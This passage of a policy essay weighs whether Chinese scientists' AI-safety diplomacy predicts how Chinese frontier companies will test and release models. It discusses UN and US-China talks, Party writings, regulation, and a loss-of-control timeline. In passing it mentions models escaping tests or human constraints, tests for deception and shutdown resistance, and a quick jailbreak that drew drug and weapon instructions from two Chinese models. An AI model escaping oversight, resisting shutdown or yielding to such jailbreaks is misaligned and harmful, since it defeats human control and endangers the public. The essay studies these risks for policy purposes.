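China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke for the government. According to Xinhua's report of his speech, he criticised exclusive technological blocs, encouraged open source, and called for better regulation, emergency response and international cooperation. He also said that people must always keep the final decision over military AI and that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI.

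Fu's support for open source suited DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have built their reputations on it. But Xinhua's report of the speech contains nothing about testing models before release or withholding dangerous ones. A government can defend its companies' business interests without committing them to any particular safety measure.

The scientists' requests reached the Council indirectly through Bengio, who had convened the first scientist dialogue with Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Bengio warned of catastrophic misuse, concentrated power and loss of control, and asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Amodei proposed common standards for testing models for loss of control and misuse. Both men were much closer to the Chinese scientists' position than Fu was. Zeng Yi had briefed the Council before, but Xinhua names no Chinese scientist among the invited speakers.

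The American speakers openly disagreed with each other. Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe, while the White House's Michael Kratsios said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Listeners could tell that the American government did not speak for Anthropic, but because China's only speaker was an ambassador, they could not tell whether DeepSeek agreed with him.

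### The talks between the two governments

In a separate channel, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, days before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Bessent announced a US-China dialogue on AI, with another meeting possible in about two months. The United States had also proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that might threaten national security. The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, counts a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" among that week's developments.

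Lim and Kok describe private-sector involvement as a missing element. That matters for an alert system because the developer is often the first to know that a model has escaped from a test or attacked someone's servers. Beijing can warn Washington about an incident at Moonshot only if the company reports it. The government could order companies to report such incidents, and that order would be far better evidence of what the companies will do than a scientist's signature.

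The scientists' visible role was to comment. Sun Chenghao is a researcher at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, whose founding chair is Fu Ying. He told Lim and Kok that the proposal could become the first US-China mechanism for managing an AI crisis. Sun liked that it did not require the two governments to trust each other first, and suggested named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. These are sensible ideas, and officials may already have heard them from his colleagues. But Lim and Kok quote him as an outside expert, and their article does not report that any scientist or company was in the room with Bessent and He.

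### The Qiushi essay

Two months after Guo complained of fear-mongering, the Party journal *Qiushi* published an essay with warnings similar to those of American safety researchers. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026) warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

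The ministry and the journal had different purposes. Guo was defending China against an American who wanted to restrict its access to chips, whereas *Qiushi* mainly explains the Party's thinking to its own officials. Xi's speech in July covered both concerns. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*, report that he wanted AI to remain under human control and opposed stretching the idea of national security too far in AI.

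An essay for a domestic audience is better evidence of official worry than a diplomat's reply to a hostile question, because it is less likely to be a performance for foreigners. But it is only one essay, and it places no requirements on developers. Foreigners who quote only Guo will underestimate how seriously some people in the Party take loss of control. Quoting only *Qiushi*, however, would make China seem closer to slowing its companies down than it is.

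### Mainly a question of mandate

The events of September bear mainly on mandate, one of the four senses in which one party can speak for another. The foreign ministry answered when American agencies accused four companies of copying, and the ambassador spoke when the Council met. The scientists had no official role in either case, and the Council invited DeepSeek and Moonshot directly rather than asking Yao or Xue Lan to speak for them. The state clearly has the authority to represent China and can force the companies to act, but in its reported statements that month it made no promise about how any of them would test a model.

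The episode is much weaker evidence about shared views, because a worried company had almost as many reasons to keep quiet as an indifferent one. The official replies gave a fair indication that Chinese developers would not slow down, but no indication of the precautions that several of them were about to take. Moonshot, for example, does not appear to have mentioned the dangers of AI to the Security Council, but a month later it released a model after removing material on cyberattacks from its training data.

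## Does the division of labour make the diplomacy credible?

In China, most of the people who discuss catastrophic AI risk with foreigners do not build frontier models, and most frontier developers rarely discuss it at all. Some analysts take the scientists' statements as a sign of what the companies will eventually do, while others think the statements mainly improve China's image. A more modest view is that the scientists raise concerns that officials, and then companies, later take up.

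Each view rests on a few premises. Most of the analysts accept premises from more than one view, so identifying who holds which premise is more useful than sorting people into camps.

### The case for credibility

The simplest version of the argument is that the scientists sincerely fear a catastrophe, China's leaders listen to them, and the state can make companies comply. What the scientists say therefore predicts what the companies will do.

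Hardly anyone disputes that the scientists are sincere. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, judged that the experts behind CnAISDA appeared genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks. Alex Colville, who is much more sceptical of Chinese AI diplomacy, also allowed in a late 2025 article for the China Media Project that some of the scientists may be sincere. He objected that nobody can assume the government shares their convictions, or that they can push against it if it does not.

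Foreigners may also hear from only some of the scientists. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the debate's quietness to "control, not consent". If that is right, the scientists who speak abroad may be the ones whose views the authorities find convenient. Each could be sincere while the group gave a misleading impression. But the authorities can't be filtering very strictly, because Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a call to prohibit superintelligence a month after Alibaba's chief executive had called it the ultimate goal.

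Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, supports a related claim, that Chinese researchers worry about the same dangers as Western ones. After the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested about 20 models in 2025, he wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that its findings "rhyme" with those of Western laboratories despite differences in politics and culture. According to AI Frontiers, the laboratory also used Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute.

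Clark's headline made the broader claim that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Colville replied in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that a model must pass the internet regulator's standards before its developer can legally launch it in China, and that those standards put political security first. Clark was relying on a laboratory's study, which no company has to act on, while Colville was relying on a standard that every company must meet. Colville also noticed that two scientists who contributed to the standard had written a paper on international AI safety with Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, so a scientist can evidently worry about catastrophe and also help write rules that protect the Party.

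Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, is the most optimistic of these analysts. He and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng appeared on Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), whose summary describes AI safety in China as much more advanced than people generally appreciate, and international coordination as "quite possible". He later wrote "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." for *TIME*, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* lists beside Concordia's frameworks and tests. Tse knows the field as well as anyone because Concordia built a good part of it, but that also gives him a stake in how others see it. His title, like Clark's, is too broad, because "China" covers scientists, ministries and companies that have behaved quite differently.

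It is harder to establish that the leaders listen. In a 2024 interview with the China Media Project, Sheehan described Yao as one of the computer scientists to whom the government listens most. Xi Jinping had sent Yao a letter congratulating him on 20 years of work in China, but the letter shows respect for Yao's career and doesn't establish that Xi agrees with his warnings. Sheehan also said that "we don't really know" how the leaders themselves understood AI.

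Lee, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, thinks the people in China who worry about frontier risks have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Lee's best evidence is an essay that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published in September 2026. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security, where he warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, better monitoring and more home-grown technology, but not slowing AI development.

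Leaders can also listen carefully to a warning and still think they can cope. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit every safety incident into a story about artificial general intelligence, whereas China's leaders look at new evidence without a preconceived conclusion. If Sheehan is right, a serious accident would persuade them more than another statement from Yao.

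### Power to compel and the will to use it

In *Red Lines* (2026), Daniel Remler, a critic of cooperation with Beijing, gives one of the strongest accounts of the state's power over companies. Remler, who works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the Party. A 2017 law obliges every organisation to assist intelligence work. Rules on algorithms and generative AI give the authorities access to training data and model parameters, and developers must register public products and pass a security assessment before deploying them.

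Remler calls the advocates of cooperation on AI safety "willfully ignorant" of how the Party uses the subject as an instrument of state power. But his description of that power helps their case as much as it hurts it. If no company can refuse the Party, persuading a few leaders would be enough to change what all nine companies do. A scientist with access to those leaders would be more worth hearing than one in a country where companies can fight the government in court.

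In practice the state's power has limits. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* cautions that bureaucrats in Beijing do not fully control the companies, and Colville gives examples of local governments that put growth ahead of safety, constantly flouting environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s. Nine prominent developers should be easier to supervise than thousands of factories, though. The more serious limit is that the state would have to act on a dangerous open-weight model before its release.

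The weakest step in the argument is the inference from what the state can do to what it will do. Singer and colleagues find that the immediate priority of China's rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023 was to protect the Party's control of information. Regulators softened the final version of the 2023 rules to give development and safety equal emphasis, because the leadership wanted growth after the pandemic.

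The government is also pushing hard for people to use AI. Its "AI+" initiative aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Lee describes Chinese policy as a tension between control and speed, with the internet regulator and the Ministry of State Security favouring control, and the economic planning agency and the industry ministry favouring speed. The planning agency and the industry ministry are also the bodies closest to the scientists' association and to the companies' safety pledge, so the officials best placed to turn the scientists' requests into obligations also have adoption targets to meet.

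In late 2025, Colville needed about five minutes to get DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give him instructions for making drugs and weapons, using a trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. The state watches both companies closely and could have ordered them to fix the fault. DeepSeek's models have become safer since then, but there is no public evidence that a state order was the reason.

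Sheehan (2026) gives the best reply on behalf of the credibility argument in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Sheehan agrees that regulation began with control of information. But regulators built a flexible system of registration, testing and technical standards for that purpose, and have since extended it to companion chatbots, agents and the labelling of AI-generated content. A regulator that already examines public models could probably add a test for help with pathogens without a new law. The state has the tools to address catastrophic risks but has not yet decided to use them that way.

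Singer and Sheehan (2025) see Chinese AI policy as alternating between control and growth, depending on how leaders judge the country's technological and economic position. If so, growth figures and the gap with American models may predict the next testing rule better than the statements the scientists sign. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly argues that total state control of laboratories would depend on each government's perception of the risk.

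*How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) offers a more hopeful precedent. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers came to sincerely believe that climate change is dangerous, with a turning point in the late 2000s. A wish for energy security would not explain why China is trying so hard to move away from coal, which it has in abundance. Chan concludes that AI safety must become a domestic priority and not look like a foreign demand.

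The reaction to Dario Amodei's proposal in September supports that lesson. An analyst at the research firm Omdia, quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. But *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that Chinese technology and policy circles, much like their American counterparts, were sceptical of a slowdown rather than flatly opposed. Chinese scientists might have more success with that audience if they argued for testing on Chinese grounds. However, climate policy had an advantage that AI safety lacks, because Chinese manufacturers make money from solar panels and electric cars, while only a few small firms make money from testing models.

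An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the state's will. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that the scientists are sincere. If they are, there is a 60% chance that the leaders take them seriously, and if the leaders do, there is a 90% chance that the state could enforce a testing rule. The chance that all three conditions hold is about 49%. If there is then a 20% chance that the leaders impose the rule, the chance that the companies end up testing by this route is only about 10%. If the chance that the leaders impose it is 70% instead, the result is about 34%. Companies may also test for their own reasons, so these are not estimates of the overall chance that they will test.

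### The case that it is mostly for show

The opposite argument is that an observer can learn nothing about the companies from what the scientists say. The people who sign the statements control no frontier models, the companies lose nothing by ignoring the statements, and Beijing gains standing abroad either way.

Colville comes closest to this position, and Remler shares his view of Beijing's motives. Remler argues that Chinese diplomats leave terms such as "AI safety" undefined abroad, hiding the authoritarian meaning these terms have at home. Lee takes a milder view and describes the companies' safety work as real. Lee thinks a developer worries most about breaking content rules, which could put it out of business, and has little attention left for a catastrophe that may be years away.

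Almost none of the signers control any models, though a few employees of Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun signed, and Zhou Bowen's state-backed laboratory trains its own large models. This lack of control matters less if a listener isn't trying to learn what the companies intend. Sheehan wants talks with Chinese officials and experts to build confidence that the other side understands a risk, not that its intentions are good. If an expert claims that China tests for a danger, a few technical questions will often reveal whether anyone has thought seriously about how to do so. Sheehan says this understanding doesn't guarantee action. He treats it as one piece of evidence about what China might do, to be combined with a careful assessment of its interests.

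An American engineer who spends a day with Zhou's staff could learn that China has people who know how to test a model for deception. That would rule out ignorance as a reason for the companies not to test, but the engineer would still not know whether Moonshot had ever contacted Zhou's staff. As a partial remedy, Singer (2026) suggests bringing companies' technical expertise into US-China talks while keeping their commercial interests in mind.

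Companies can indeed ignore the scientists without penalty. Defenders of the diplomacy can answer that a Western executive's signature guarantees little either. Colville himself writes that many frontier companies have abandoned the safety commitments they made at international summits, although he doesn't name the companies. In July 2023, about five weeks after the extinction-risk statement that Sam Altman signed was published, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported the following year, citing people familiar with the work, that the research team never received it.

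This answer lowers the value of Western signatures without raising the value of Chinese ones. OpenAI had made a promise, so journalists could compare its conduct with its words and report the difference. This was a real but mild penalty, and outsiders learned something about OpenAI's priorities from the broken promise. Andrew Yao's signature gives outsiders no company promise to check. Still, the comparison shows that a mandate is not enough to make a statement credible, and that foreign officials who discount Yao should not then take Altman at his word.

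There is good evidence that Beijing wants international standing. China was not in the international network of AI safety institutes when it began, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes CnAISDA as a way to join the international discussion. Singer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the government's motives, though they think the scientists are sincere. Colville found a commentary in which an official expert says the AI Safety Governance Framework serves to "gain international trust" and so helps Chinese AI expand abroad. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, also thought that Beijing's growing concern remained tied to geopolitical competition.

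But a government can benefit from an arrangement it did not design. According to Singer and colleagues, some Chinese experts had worried about catastrophic AI since at least the late 2010s, before there was an international network to join. In 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become China's safety institute, and websites appeared claiming to represent one. Rumours circulated for months before anything official emerged. This looks more like academics competing for a role than a ministry assigning roles to them.

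The split between the people who discuss AI safety and the people who build frontier models also exists in the West. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell do not run frontier companies, and hardly anyone from a leading Western laboratory has signed the dialogue statements. Professors have time for conferences and can speak more freely than employees, and organisers of a scientific dialogue tend to invite scientists. If the Chinese government had designed the separation, it would probably also have discouraged company leaders from signing, yet Zhipu's chief executive endorsed the red lines in Beijing.

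A wish for standing can even lead to real improvements. Foreign customers who download a Chinese model can test its safeguards, so a developer that wants their trust has a reason to fix the faults they are likely to find. The incentive is weaker for faults that only the developer can see.

Colville expected the government's commitment to open source to prevent such improvements. He thought the likely solutions would make models less accessible, and that a speech by Xi promising more cooperation on open source had made it impossible to reverse that commitment. He was partly wrong, because companies could restrict their models without closing them entirely. In 2026 Zhipu released one model's weights in stages and Moonshot reduced another's hacking ability, while Beijing went on praising open source.

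Critics and defenders sometimes disagree because they emphasise different parts of the same text, such as the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025. Remler points to its warnings about "challenges to existing social order" and supply chain safety, and regards Chinese AI governance as an instrument of political control. Sheehan and Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), treat it as a guide to how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks, and highlight its concern about loss of control. The framework raises both sets of concerns but does not bind companies to act on either.

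### The scientists as an early indicator

The third argument requires only that the scientists' concerns regularly reach official policy and then, after some delay, the companies. A foreign government could then use the scientists' statements to forecast policy and company behaviour, even if the scientists don't speak for the companies or control anything.

Singer and colleagues hold the first half of this view. They describe how a worry among a small group of scientists grew into a national institution, and suggest that the group may be laying a foundation for regulation, but they don't claim that companies will follow. In their later article for AI Frontiers, they wrote that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action, and that its real test would be whether it could move China from talking about frontier risks to reducing them.

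Loss of control is a fair test case for the argument, because the scientists have raised it as a concern for years and at least one company's published tests now cover it.

| Date | Scientists | State and state-backed bodies | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2010s | Some technical experts begin to worry about catastrophic risks | | |
| 2021 | | Ethical norms call for AI to remain under human control | |
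| October 2023 | First dialogue statement asks for audits and shutdown procedures | | |
| November 2023 | | China signs the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI | |
| July 2024 | | Party leaders call for an AI safety supervision system | |
| July 2025 | Shanghai statement on deceptive AI | Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes tests of 18 models | |
| September 2025 | | Second governance framework includes loss of control | |
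| February 2026 | | CAICT announces a benchmark that covers loss of control | |
| November 2026 | | | DeepSeek's commissioned assessment covers loss of control |

The order of events roughly fits the argument and gives it some support. The scientists worried first, official texts followed, and a company's published test came last.

The delay is a problem, though, because a forecast that may come true in four months or five years is not much help to someone who needs to know about the next model. The DeepSeek assessment came 37 months after the first dialogue statement, about five years after the ethical norms of 2021 and 14 months after the second framework. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for frontier risks earlier without publishing the results, so the true delay may be shorter than any of these. Zhipu, by contrast, staged the release of GLM-5.3 only four months after the scientists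 in London had asked for extra care with open weights.

Official texts are also hard to date, because many are vague. The Party's 2024 decision did not say which risks the supervision system should address. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while the call for research on the safety and controllability of general-purpose models came from a provincial official's article in the *People's Daily*. jacquesthibs points out that even the *Qiushi* essay of November 2026, which warned of a threat to human survival, may express the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy.

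Using loss of control as the example also makes the argument look stronger than it is, because that concern did reach a company. In October 2023 the same scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. More than three years later, none of the nine companies is known to have made a similar promise. A fair test would count how many of all the requests in the scientists' statements the companies eventually met.

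Foreign influence could also explain the sequence. Singer and colleagues largely credit events abroad, especially the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes and Chinese experts began to want one. Visitors have also tried to persuade people in person. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a trip to China that spring to make "the American case" on loss of control.

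Foreign pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because a body concerned only with pleasing foreigners could have dropped the subject of catastrophic risk by early 2025. Interest in it had faded by then in several other countries, and neither France nor India mentioned the difficulty of controlling advanced AI when they announced their institutes in January. CnAISDA's founding document, presented in Paris the next month, still called for early warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks.

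Stronger models are a more serious rival explanation. Developers had little reason to test whether a chatbot would resist shutdown before they gave it tools and long tasks. By 2026 Chinese companies had agents that did such work. If growing abilities caused the tests, each company should have started testing when its own models became capable enough, regardless of what the scientists had signed or when. The cluster of safety measures in the autumn of 2026 fits that pattern fairly well.

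Chinese companies may also be following American ones. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to piggyback on American work on alignment and security. An observer who ignored the scientists and predicted that Chinese companies would copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety practices after a couple of years, including system cards, outside tests and early access for defenders, would have been quite accurate.

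The scientists and the American laboratories usually recommend similar precautions, so it is hard to tell whom the Chinese companies are following. But the scientists want to restrict AI self-improvement, while the leading American laboratories are pursuing it, as are Zhipu and Tencent. Zhipu says that people still review high-risk changes, so it has not clearly crossed the scientists' red line, but it is spending money on self-improvement, as the American laboratories are.

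Zhou Bowen's working group on AI safety standards will soon provide a better test of the early-indicator argument. Concordia AI reports that at the group's first meeting, on March 31, 2026, Zhou told it that China should be "anticipating frontier risks in advance". His vice-chairs include Wei Kai of CAICT and an official from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Four days after the meeting, the parent committee published priorities that included the safety of agents, but also companion chatbots and data protection, which are closer to regulators' existing work.

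If the group writes a standard that requires tests for loss of control, it will matter which companies start testing afterwards. DeepSeek has already paid for such a test, so another from DeepSeek would prove little. If a different company published its first within a few months of the standard, it would be much easier to connect a scientist's warning to a company's conduct.
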